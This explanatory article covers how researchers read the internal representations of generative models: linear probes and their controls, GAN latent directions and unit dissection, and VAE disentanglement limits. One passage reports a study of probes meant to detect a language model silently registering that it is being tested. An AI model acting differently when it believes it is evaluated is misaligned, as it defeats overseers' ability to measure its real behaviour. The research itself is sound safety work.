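# What the internal representations of generative models show about what the networks have learned

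## Generative models and how their internal representations are read

A generative model is a neural network that produces data such as images, text or game moves, or predicts how such data continue. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, with many adjustable constants called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the output fits a large set of examples. Neupert, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Lecture Notes*, a machine-learning course for scientists, distinguish generative from discriminative models by the probability each approximates. A generative model approximates P(x), the probability of the data themselves, so one can draw new samples from it, whereas a discriminative model approximates P(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, such as the probability that a given picture shows a cat.

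A generative model computes thousands of intermediate numbers between input and output. Nobody gives the model a definition of a face or the rules of a game, but researchers have long asked whether these numbers stand for anything a person would recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the question back at least to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that the units of a small network could come to encode interpretable features of the concepts in its training data. Researchers usually call these numbers representations, meaning whatever inside the network stands for an input or for an output that is still being formed.

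### Four kinds of model

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent variables, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. (Strictly, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each variable, and a random draw fixes the value.) Training penalises poor reconstructions and latent variables that stray far from a standard bell curve. After training, the decoder can turn random values drawn from the bell curve into a plausible new image.

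A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, with no encoder. The generator turns a random vector into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated.

A diffusion model is trained on images with random noise mixed in and learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise in each of many passes. A text prompt can guide every pass.

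An autoregressive transformer works on sequences. It computes a probability for every possible next item (a piece of a word, say, or a move in a board game), a program picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. Inside, each position in the sequence carries a vector through the layers. As Barez and colleagues set it out, with some technical steps left aside, each layer only adds to that vector:

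h′ = h(previous layer) + Attention(h(previous layer))

h(this layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, a small neural network, transforms each position separately. Because each layer adds its output to the existing vector, information added early can still be present many layers later, whether or not any later step uses it.

Researchers can study two things in these designs, latent vectors and activations. A GAN or a variational autoencoder generates the whole picture from its latent vector, which an experimenter can choose freely. Activations are the values that a network's units take, layer by layer, as it processes a particular input. A transformer that writes text has activations but no latent vector to start from. A diffusion model has both its starting noise and the activations of every denoising pass. Latent vectors and activations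 require different evidence. Changing a GAN's latent vector generally changes the picture, so researchers need to establish whether the change amounts to one nameable property. With activations, it is easy to find a pattern that matches a property but much harder to show that the rest of the network depends on that pattern.

### Three ways of reading

The oldest method is to run many inputs through the network, collect those that give a unit its highest values, and look for what they have in common. Barez and colleagues recount how Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014) found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier and more complex patterns deeper in, and how Andrej Karpathy and others (2015) found units in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The method takes patience, and its weakness is that it relies on a person to spot the pattern.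 A unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a property may be spread over many units, none of which is worth examining alone.

Researchers are therefore interested in directions. Suppose a layer has just two units, and a picture of a face gives them the values (2, 1). Suppose also that smiling corresponds to the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of smile in the picture is then the projection of (2, 1) onto v, which is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding three times v moves the vector to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the amount of smile to 5. Moving the original vector any distance along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to v, leaves the amount at 2. Neither unit is a "smile unit", since both carry part of the property and can carry parts of others. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same. The idea that a network stores its concepts as directions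 like this is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite a fair number of counterexamples.

A probe finds such directions from labelled examples. It is a small model that predicts a property from activations, and the linear form, which most studies prefer, is

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation vector, W and b are fitted to the examples, and g turns the result into probabilities (if the property is a category) or leaves it alone (if it is a number). The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. For a yes-or-no property W is a single row of numbers, in other words a direction. A nonlinear probe puts one or more hidden layers in the place of W. Researchers score probes on examples held back from the fitting, by accuracy for categories and for numbers by R², which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average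 and 1 for a perfect one.

The third way is to intervene by changing the internal numbers and observing the output. One can add a multiple of a direction, as with the smile above. One can delete the direction by subtracting the projection, which changes (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6) and the smile reading to 0. One can also copy part of the activations from one input into the processing of another and see whether the output shifts toward that of the first input. If the reading is right, the output should change as predicted. Even then, Barez and colleagues urge some caution, because changing the activations along a direction can disturb several features at once or affect the output through a path the network does not normally use.

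### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a probe on a language model's activations gives the tense of a sentence with 90% accuracy. At least four different claims might follow.

1. The property can be decoded. A probe on the activations does better than chance.
2. It can be decoded beyond what the input gives away. If a simple list of words like "yesterday" and "will" already gives 85%, most of the 90% needs no explanation from inside the network.
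3. The network uses it. Changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the tense of the verbs that the model writes next.
4. The reading still holds on new data. A probe fitted on novels also works on court records.

A network may well use a property that is plain from the input, and it may compute a subtle one that has no effect on its output. Yet inferring that a network uses a property because a probe can decode it is common enough that Barez and colleagues list it first among the inappropriate uses of probing.

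### What a probe score leaves open

A deterministic calculation can't add information to its input, so a layer never contains more information about a property than the input did. If a layer preserves the input completely, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. High accuracy might then result only from what the probe learned.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representations it reads or the probe's own ability to memorise. The probes predicted words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random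 tags, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe did nearly as well on random tags, its accuracy on real parts of speech is little evidence of what ELMo has learned. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

The control has a weakness because the random tags are still determined by the word, and activations usually reveal the word, so a probe may be able to recover the tags from the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own method scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had ranked it as the most selective. It is probably best to treat selectivity as a warning about flexible probes and give little weight to the exact figure.

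Another comparison, the untrained baseline, applies the same probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that when the probe had all the available labelled data, their best trained models beat untrained ones by only a few percentage points. A random network still preserves information about its input, and a probe with enough examples can learn the task from that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test against many randomised copies of a network. In one case, a linear probe could still predict the locations of named places with an R² of about 0.38 when every layer after the trained word vectors was randomised.

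### Floor, ceiling and headroom

An untrained baseline shows what training added. It does not show how much of the score simple facts about the input would have given by themselves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a single-author preprint of October 2026, proposes placing every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a declared set of simple inputs, such as counts of the letter sequences in a place name. The ceiling is the best score available from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

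(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe has an R² of 0.6, with a ceiling of 1 and a floor of 0.5, it recovers 0.1 out of a possible 0.5, or 0.20. With a floor of 0.1, the same probe recovers 0.5 out of a possible 0.9, or about 0.56. An R² below the floor gives a negative result.

In Garg's analysis of scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, the probe achieved similar shares of the headroom on two datasets, 57% and 52%, even though it scored 0.81 on the first and 0.57 on the second. The floor was also much higher on the first dataset, at 0.60 compared with 0.13.

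The formula is reliable only if its floor and ceiling are accurate, because setting either too low inflates the result. The floor depends on which inputs the researcher counts as simple. When the ceiling is unknown, Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower the result. As Garg acknowledges, the method does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. The method is new and so far rests on one person's work, but the arithmetic is simple, and anyone with the inputs and labels can repeat it.

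### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from a language model's activations to test whether the model used it. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property to the activations of BERT, which is trained to fill in blanked-out words. They deleted the probe's directions from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations.

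A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When the word to be predicted was visible in the input, removing the phrase information changed prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the word was masked, accuracy fell by less than a point. Removing detailed part-of-speech information with the word visible reduced accuracy from 94% to 12%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much accuracy fell after removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still carry them in later ones, so the test only shows whether the model uses information after the layer where it is removed.

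Part of the drop in accuracy came from the removal method itself. Removing parts of speech meant deleting 585 directions in a model with 768 dimensions, and deleting 585 random directions also lowered accuracy, to 56%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of three properties. They then tried two gentler methods, which need only one direction per category. With these, removing parts of speech lowered accuracy to between 65% and 71%, while deleting the same number of random directions barely changed it. BERT seems to rely on parts of speech, but much less than it first appeared. Dobrzeniecka and her colleagues had no data to recheck the result for phrase boundaries.

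Deleting too little also misleads. Many studies delete only the direction their probe found and, if the output doesn't change, conclude that the network didn't use the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the error with a network that stores the value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe that reads the first copy. Deletion leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy, and the rest of the network may do the same. In small models that tracked brackets or running totals, Jiang found that a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy in every case checked. Fuller erasure showed that most of the task performance depended on representations that had seemed unused. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

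Several recent papers report information that probes can decode but the network does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a model in which probes could read three properties of a bracket sequence, but only one affected performance when disturbed. Whether the other two are unused depends on whether a newly trained probe would also have failed to read them after the deletion. This objection does not apply to experiments that add information. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a language model's activations revealed how expert its conversation partner was, most clearly at layer 8. Injecting the difference between expert and novice at layer 8 did nothing, while injecting it past the midpoint of the network recovered most of the effect on the output. The experiment covered only one model and 28 synthetic conversations, but it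 suggests that the layer where a probe scores best can be the wrong place to look for evidence that the model uses the information.

### New data

A probe can pass all of these tests and still be detecting something specific to the examples used to build it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes meant to detect whether a language model registers, without saying so, that it is being tested. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. One probe scored 0.931 on a benchmark of reasoning problems and would have looked nearly perfect if tested only there. Its median over four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, and it scored below chance on a collection of everyday chat.

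A lower score on new data does not always mean that the reading has failed. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate, a task that depends on a hidden quantity, the true variation between studies. On a different kind of data, the probe's R² for a target that depends on this variation dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The task was simple enough to compute the highest possible R² exactly, and this ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less evidence about the variation. The share of headroom that the probe recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

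## Generative adversarial networks: directions and units that change a picture

Between about 2015 and 2021, GANs made the most realistic generated pictures, and much of the early research on what image generators learn was about GANs. They were also convenient to study because an experimenter can set the latent vector directly.

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, built a generator that starts with a vector of 100 random numbers. The first layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and arranges the results as a very small grid with many channels, each holding one value per grid position. Each of the next four layers enlarges the grid and recombines the channels, and the last outputs a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels. Only the starting vector is random, so a given vector always produces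 the same picture.

Nearby vectors produce similar pictures. Using a model trained on about three million bedroom photographs, Radford and colleagues moved in small steps from one random vector to another. Every picture along the way looked like a plausible bedroom, and in one series a room with no window gradually gained a very large one. A generator that had only memorised its training photographs would more likely have jumped from one photograph to another.

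### Adding and subtracting faces

Researchers already knew that arithmetic worked on word vectors, the lists of numbers that some language software uses for words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out closest to "queen". Radford and colleagues tried the same with faces. They picked out generated pictures of smiling women, neutral women and neutral men and computed

z(smiling woman) − z(neutral woman) + z(neutral man)

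The generator turned the result into a smiling man. The same sum done on the pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces.

With one vector per term, the results were unstable. With the average of three vectors per term, they were consistent. The paper gives no reason, but the arithmetic suggests one. Write the smiling woman's vector as w + s + e₁, where w is what the women have in common, s is the smile and e₁ is everything peculiar to that one picture, such as the hair and the background. The neutral woman is then w + e₂, the neutral man is m + e₃, and the sum is

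m + s + (e₁ − e₂ + e₃)

The resulting vector contains the smile, but also the peculiarities of three different pictures. If these are independent, their combined variance is three times that of an ordinary picture, and the vector probably lies outside the range used to train the generator. Averaging three examples per term divides the variance by three, which returns it to that of an ordinary picture.

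*GANspection* (2019) reports the same smiling man from a later generator, and a similar result for hair. In all of these cases, the researchers chose which pictures to show and did not report how often the method failed. Radford and colleagues' "turn" vector is somewhat better evidence. They made it from averaged faces looking left and right, and when they added it to random faces, the heads turned, so it worked on faces that were not used to make it.

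### Finding directions systematically

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network, trained on the labelled celebrity photographs in CelebA, to score each face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a linear boundary between the latent vectors of the two groups. The attribute's direction, n, is perpendicular to this boundary. For age, replacing a face's latent vector z with z + αn makes the face older if α is positive and younger if α is negative. Random vectors almost never lie more than five units from a boundary, and faces pushed further than that stop looking like the same person.

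On 6,000 clear-cut faces not used to fit the boundaries, accuracy ranged from 95.6% (glasses) to 100% (pose). On 480,000 random faces, it ranged from 75.3% (age) to 90.3% (pose). The random faces are the fairer test because most faces are not extreme cases, but even these results lack a baseline. Glasses are rare in this generator's pictures, so always answering "no glasses" might match the 80.1% accuracy reported for glasses.

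A search that relies on labels can find only attributes that someone has labelled. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) instead used principal component analysis, which needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They applied it to StyleGAN, a generator that first converts z into a second vector, w, and feeds w into every layer. They computed 512 components from a million random samples of w. Roughly the first 20 controlled viewpoint and layout, and later ones controlled colour and detail. For BigGAN, which has no w, they analysed the activations of an early layer and used regression to find the corresponding directions in z.

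Principal components have no labels, so a person has to move a slider for each one, look at the pictures and decide what has changed. Härkönen and colleagues chose their published edits this way. They also had to restrict many edits to certain layers. For example, the second component for faces changed both head rotation and gender, but applying it only to the first three layers gave a fairly pure rotation.

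Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, searched for directions that are easy to tell apart. Their method trains two things together, a list of K directions and a second network. The second network sees two pictures, one from z and one from z moved a distance ε along direction k, and has to work out k and ε. Training minimises

(error in identifying k) + 0.25 × (error in estimating ε)

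A direction that changes several things at once is easy to confuse with others, so the training should favour directions with one distinct effect. In BigGAN, the search found a direction that whitens the background and leaves the main object unchanged, although nobody had specified that effect in advance.

Voynov and Babenko tested this direction outside the generator. They marked the pixels that turned white as background, trained a separate network on the resulting outlines, and ran it on real photographs. The network's average error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was competitive with methods that used similarly little labelling. The direction evidently captures something about objects and backgrounds that also holds for real photographs.

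### Age and glasses

Making a face older with InterFaceGAN often added glasses or made the face more masculine. Shen and colleagues measured this kind of entanglement by the cosine of the angle between two attributes' directions (0 for a right angle, 1 for identical directions) and by the correlation between the attributes' scores across all 500,000 generated faces.

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation across generated faces |
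|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

They attribute the pattern to the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. Something like it also follows from their mathematics. They assume that an attribute's score is proportional to the projection of z onto its direction, and z is drawn from a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. It follows that the correlation between two attributes equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. A generator that reproduces a population in which age and glasses go together therefore can't have the two directions at right angles, because it would then give glasses to too few old people.

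The agreement between the columns supports the linear picture, but it does not show where the correlation came from, because both columns depend on the same scoring network. If that network scores faces as older because they have glasses, the fitted age direction will include glasses even if the generator draws age and glasses independently. Human labels on a sample of generated faces would help show whether the correlation comes from the generator or the scoring network.

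Shen and colleagues removed the unwanted part by projection. If n₁ is the age direction and n₂ the glasses direction, both of length 1, the corrected age direction is

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

where n₁ · n₂ is the cosine between them. Let the glasses direction be (1, 0). An age direction with the measured cosine of 0.38 is then (0.38, 0.925). Moving ten units along it raises the glasses reading by 3.8. Subtracting 0.38 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.925), and movement along that leaves the glasses reading where it was. With corrections of this kind, they made faces older without making them more masculine, and added glasses without changing age or gender. The generator could evidently draw the less usual combinations. It had learned how often the attributes occur together, and the uncorrected direction followed those frequencies.

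The correction failed on StyleGAN's w vectors. The age direction added glasses even though it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, which left almost nothing to subtract. The glasses reading stayed about the same while glasses appeared on the face, so it no longer tracked the picture. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) state in *InterFaceGAN* that projection can separate two attributes only if they do not share the same subspace. They expect sharing to be rare in a space of many dimensions, but the failure in w suggests that two directions with a small cosine are not always independent.

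Härkönen and colleagues found that some edits were entangled with other features. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while a family car appeared in woods or city streets. They think this pairing is plausible for marketing photographs but report no count of how often it occurs in them. The influence of the training data is clearer in another case, where no component moved a face sideways and the training set consisted of carefully aligned faces. They also found "disallowed combinations": the wrinkles edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and makeup barely changed male faces.

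An entangled direction can reflect either a defect of the method or a correlation the network learned, and trying to separate the attributes helps show which. Restricting the edit to certain layers separated head rotation from gender, so much of that mixing came from applying the direction to every layer. The failure to add wrinkles to a child's face looks more like a limit of the generator itself, although a failed edit along one direction doesn't rule out another latent vector that produces a wrinkled child.

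### Whether people notice the same changes

Voynov and Babenko asked eleven people with a background in machine learning whether each direction had a consistent effect and changed a single, easily interpreted thing. On handwritten digits, the raters' approval averaged 47% for the discovered directions and 6% for random ones. On celebrity faces, it averaged 30% and 29%, even though a network could tell the discovered directions from one another with 90% accuracy, compared with 60% for random ones.

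For BigGAN, the raters' approval averaged 66% for the coordinate axes of z, compared with 69% for the discovered directions and 19% for random ones. This is surprising because z has the same spread in every direction, so its axes should be no better than random directions, as Härkönen and colleagues point out for StyleGAN. Training can apparently give the axes a role in the generator that the distribution of z does not give them.

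Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, started with people's descriptions of visual changes. To collect them, they computed 1,280 directions, most chosen to change the activations of some layer of BigGAN as little as possible, so that each altered only part of what a picture shows. They showed online workers before-and-after pairs of pictures in four kinds of scene (cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets) and asked for a sentence or two about what had changed. The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once.

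Most descriptions mentioned several changes. To give each word a direction of its own, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that the directions add up:

d(tall red building) ≈ d(tall) + d(red) + d(building)

They then solved for the word directions that best fitted all the descriptions at once. They admit that this is a simplification, because "red" means different colours in hair and in brick.

New workers then saw a starting picture and four altered versions, and had to choose the version that matched a word. Guessing would give 25%. They chose correctly 66% of the time, and did better than chance for 94% of the words. Colours and lighting were easiest. In kitchens, every worker recognised "blue", but workers chose correctly 13% of the time for "table", which is below chance. When a direction came from one kind of scene and was tested on another, accuracy averaged 39%. Schwettmann and colleagues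 describe this as recognition "a majority of the time", which is inconsistent with their table. For two-word combinations, workers chose correctly 44% of the time, but the alternatives were harder and often contained one of the two words.

They also compared how closely people agreed when describing three sets of 600 directions: their own, GANSpace's and random ones. By similarity of meaning, agreement was 0.393 for their own, 0.375 for random directions and 0.343 for GANSpace's. By overlap of words, random directions came first and their own came last. GANSpace's directions scored below random ones on both measures. GANSpace's inventors picked edits by hand and restricted them to certain layers, so this is not quite a fair test of the method as they used it, but it does show how much those two steps contributed. The directions of greatest variation in a network are not necessarily the ones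 people find easiest to describe.

### Units that draw objects

Directions in latent space change a whole picture, so researchers examined channels inside the generator to find which ones produce a particular object. Radford and colleagues had already tried this with windows. They marked 52 windows by hand in generated bedrooms, trained a probe to distinguish window locations from others, and removed the 200 channels to which the probe gave positive weight for "window". The generator then produced bedrooms mostly without windows, often with a door or a mirror in their place, but picture quality was worse.

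Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made this systematic in *GAN Dissection*. They treated each channel as a unit, enlarged its map to the size of the picture, and marked the area where its value exceeded a threshold. A segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class such as tree or sofa, marked the objects. They scored the match between a unit and an object by dividing the area the two share by the total area covered by either, over many pictures. If a unit is active on 40 pixels, trees cover 50 and the two share 30, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. Actual scores were lower. One unit in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, across different colours, shapes and viewpoints. The study used a lenient cutoff, counting any score above 0.05 as a match.

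The labels depend on the segmentation network, which can be wrong. It labelled units "sky" and "building" in an older, less realistic generator of bedrooms. Bau and colleagues therefore had people label 512 units of a living-room generator, and for 201 of them at least half the answers used the same word. The automatic method had confident labels for 154 of these, and people rated 149 of the labels accurate. The other five show the danger of judging a unit only by the pictures that activate it most. People saw the top 20 pictures for one unit and called it a sofa unit, but across 1,000 pictures it responded mostly to ceilings.

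A unit can overlap with an object without causing it to appear, so Bau and colleagues forced units off (to zero) and on (to a value typical of the object). They measured the causal effect of a set of units as the amount of the object when the units were on minus the amount when they were off. In pictures of churches, switching off more tree units removed more trees but left the buildings in place. In conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units was enough to remove most people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it, but they did not test this separately.

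Switching on 20 door units at one point in a church picture added a door if the point was on a building, but not if it was in the sky or on a tree. Doors appeared especially where there were already windows or bricks, and their size, angle and material suited the wall. The forced change was identical each time, but its effects in later layers were larger near buildings than near trees or sky, so those layers must combine the door signal with information about the surroundings. Bau and colleagues left open how the layers suppress the signal in the sky.

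In another experiment, the researchers spent about ten minutes identifying 20 units that seemed to cause blotches and distortions, then switched them off. A standard measure of the pictures' distance from real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, they switched off 20 random units, which left the distance at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures 72.4% of the time.

### After GANs

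In the early 2020s, diffusion models replaced GANs in most general-purpose image generators, and researchers began to look for editing directions in the activations of the diffusion models' denoising networks. Those who still worked with GANs kept using the older methods. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) applies Voynov and Babenko's search to medical images, and the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still describes GAN Dissection as a way to find which units produce an object.

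In *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, Asperti and Tonelli (2022) found that a linear map could convert one face model's latent vectors into another's while largely preserving pose, colours and overall appearance, even between a GAN and a variational autoencoder. As few as 150 face pictures were enough to define the map. They call the result preliminary, but if it holds, the main directions in these spaces depend more on the faces than on the network that learned them.

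## Variational autoencoders: whether each latent variable can be given a meaning

Many researchers tried to train variational autoencoders so that each latent variable would represent one meaningful property, such as size or brightness, instead of looking for meaningful directions after training, as researchers did with GANs. They call such a latent space disentangled. With such a space, one could find out what the model has learned by changing one variable at a time and watching how the picture changes, without using labels or searching for directions.

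### The training objective

Let x be an image and z its latent vector. The encoder's means μ and spreads σ define a distribution q(z|x), with one bell curve per latent variable, and the decoder turns a draw from it into p(x|z), a distribution over images. The distribution that supplies z for new images, the prior p(z), is normally a standard Gaussian, in which the variables are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Training maximises the average over all training images of

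E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability, averaged over draws of z. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image lies from the prior. For a single latent variable it is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder gives a variable a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the variable carries no information. A mean of 2 with a spread of 0.1 specifies the image's position on that axis quite precisely, and the penalty is about 3.8. The number β multiplies this penalty and so controls how strongly training discourages such precision. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, β is 1.

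### Why a larger β might separate the factors

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, raised β above 1. They reasoned that a larger β forces the encoder to describe images compactly. If the images come from independent factors, such as size and position, the most compact description should give each factor its own variable. A prior with independent variables should encourage the same result. They offered this as a hypothesis, without proof.

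Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, split the average penalty into two parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) || p(z))

Here I(x; z) is the information that the latent vector carries about the image, and q(z) is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole data set. Raising β therefore makes the encoder discard detail, which blurs the pictures, and pushes the latent variables towards being independent of one another across the data set. Some later methods, including FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty only for dependence between the variables.

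In pictures of celebrity faces, single variables of the β-VAE changed head rotation, expression or hairstyle, whereas the ordinary model's rotation variable also changed expression, glasses and gender. On chairs, the β-VAE had variables for width and leg style, and it could draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination missing from the training data. Higgins and colleagues had to tune β, using values from 4 to 250 depending on the data. They found that too high a value mixed the factors again, because too little information got through for every factor to have its own variable.

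### Scoring disentanglement on synthetic shapes

To measure the effect, Higgins and colleagues drew 737,280 pictures of hearts, ovals and squares, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Their score works as follows:

1. Pick a factor, such as size.
2. Generate pairs of pictures that share the same size and differ at random in everything else.
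3. Encode both pictures and take the absolute difference of each latent variable.
4. Average the differences over many pairs, and have a linear classifier work out from them which factor was the same within each pair.

The score is the classifier's accuracy. If one variable encodes only size, its difference will be close to zero whenever size is the shared factor, which makes that factor easy for the classifier to identify.

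| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN (trained with some labels) | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23% |
| Principal components of the pixels | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained variational autoencoder | 44.14% |

Guessing would score at most 25%, so even an untrained network scores well above chance. Principal components, which need no neural network, beat the ordinary autoencoder by more than 20 points. The β-VAE closes about 95% of the gap between the principal components' score and 100%, which is a strong result for these shapes.

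A score near 100% does not imply one variable per property, though. The β-VAE used two variables for rotation, roughly a sine and a cosine, and Higgins and colleagues list no variable for shape. They write that the variables are "not guaranteed" to match the factors people would choose, although they found such matches very common. They recommend choosing β either by this score, which requires labels, or by looking at the pictures. Either way, a person supplies information that the training images do not contain.

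### A rotation that the data cannot reveal

Locatello and colleagues proved that some such information is unavoidable. The argument is easiest to follow with two latent variables. Suppose a decoder draws discs, z₁ controls their size and z₂ their brightness, and the prior is a standard Gaussian. The density of the prior at (z₁, z₂) is

(1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Seen from above, the prior is a round cloud, and it looks the same after any rotation.

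Now rotate the code by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

A second decoder can compensate by first undoing the rotation, with z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and then drawing the disc as before. A disc with size 1 and brightness 0 had the code (1, 0) and now has the code (0.71, −0.71), but the picture is the same. Since u has the same Gaussian distribution as z, the second model produces every picture as often as the first.

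The axes mean something different, however. One step along z₁ raises the size by 1 and leaves the brightness unchanged, whereas one step along u₁ raises both by 0.71. One step along u₂ lowers the size by 0.71 and raises the brightness by 0.71. Both models predict the same distribution of pictures, so more pictures would not help to choose between them.

Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, where the decoder is linear (Moran and Aragam, 2026, *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*). The theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows that, for any prior with a density over two or more independent variables, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one.

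The proof reduces the general case to the Gaussian one by stretching each variable separately until its values follow a bell curve, rotating, and then reversing the stretching. Suppose size and brightness are spread evenly over a square, each ranging from 0 to 1. Simply rotating the square would push its corners outside the allowed range. With the stretching, the point (0.84, 0.50) first moves to (1, 0), the rotation moves it to (0.71, −0.71), and reversing the stretching moves it to (0.76, 0.24). Doing this to every point leaves the square as evenly filled as before.

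### What the theorem rules out

The theorem implies that no method using only the pictures, without further assumptions about how they arose, can be guaranteed to find the variables that produced them. A good fit to the data and independent latent variables are therefore not enough to conclude that an axis stands for one factor.

The rotated code still contains the information. Size is now (u₁ − u₂)/√2, so a linear probe trained with labels recovers it as accurately as before. The theorem also does not affect directions found with labels in GANs, such as the one for age, because the labels provide information that the pictures alone do not. It is also still possible to test what a variable does in a particular trained decoder. If changing the variable changes only the size of the disc, then it controls size in that model, but whether another, equally good model would have the same variable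 remains open.

Twisting the latent space, so that each point turns around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, also leaves the Gaussian unchanged, and is more disruptive than a rotation. After a twist, no straight direction corresponds to size, so a linear probe would read size poorly.

Locatello and colleagues state that disentanglement may still succeed in practice, because real data have structure and training methods favour some solutions over others. The usual encoder, for example, gives each variable a separate mean and spread, so it can represent an oval region of latent space only if the oval lies along the axes. Rotating the code would tilt the oval and lower the training objective, even though the distribution of pictures would stay the same. This may partly explain why β-VAEs so often produced readable axes. Whether the preferred axes match the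 factors a person has in mind still depends on the data.

### Twelve thousand models

To test how well the preferences of existing methods work, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, including β-VAE, on seven data sets. For each method and data set, they used six strengths of the extra penalty and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. All models had the same architecture and ten latent variables. The data sets contained simple shapes, toys, cars and rendered 3D scenes with known factors, so the researchers could compute six disentanglement scores for the models.

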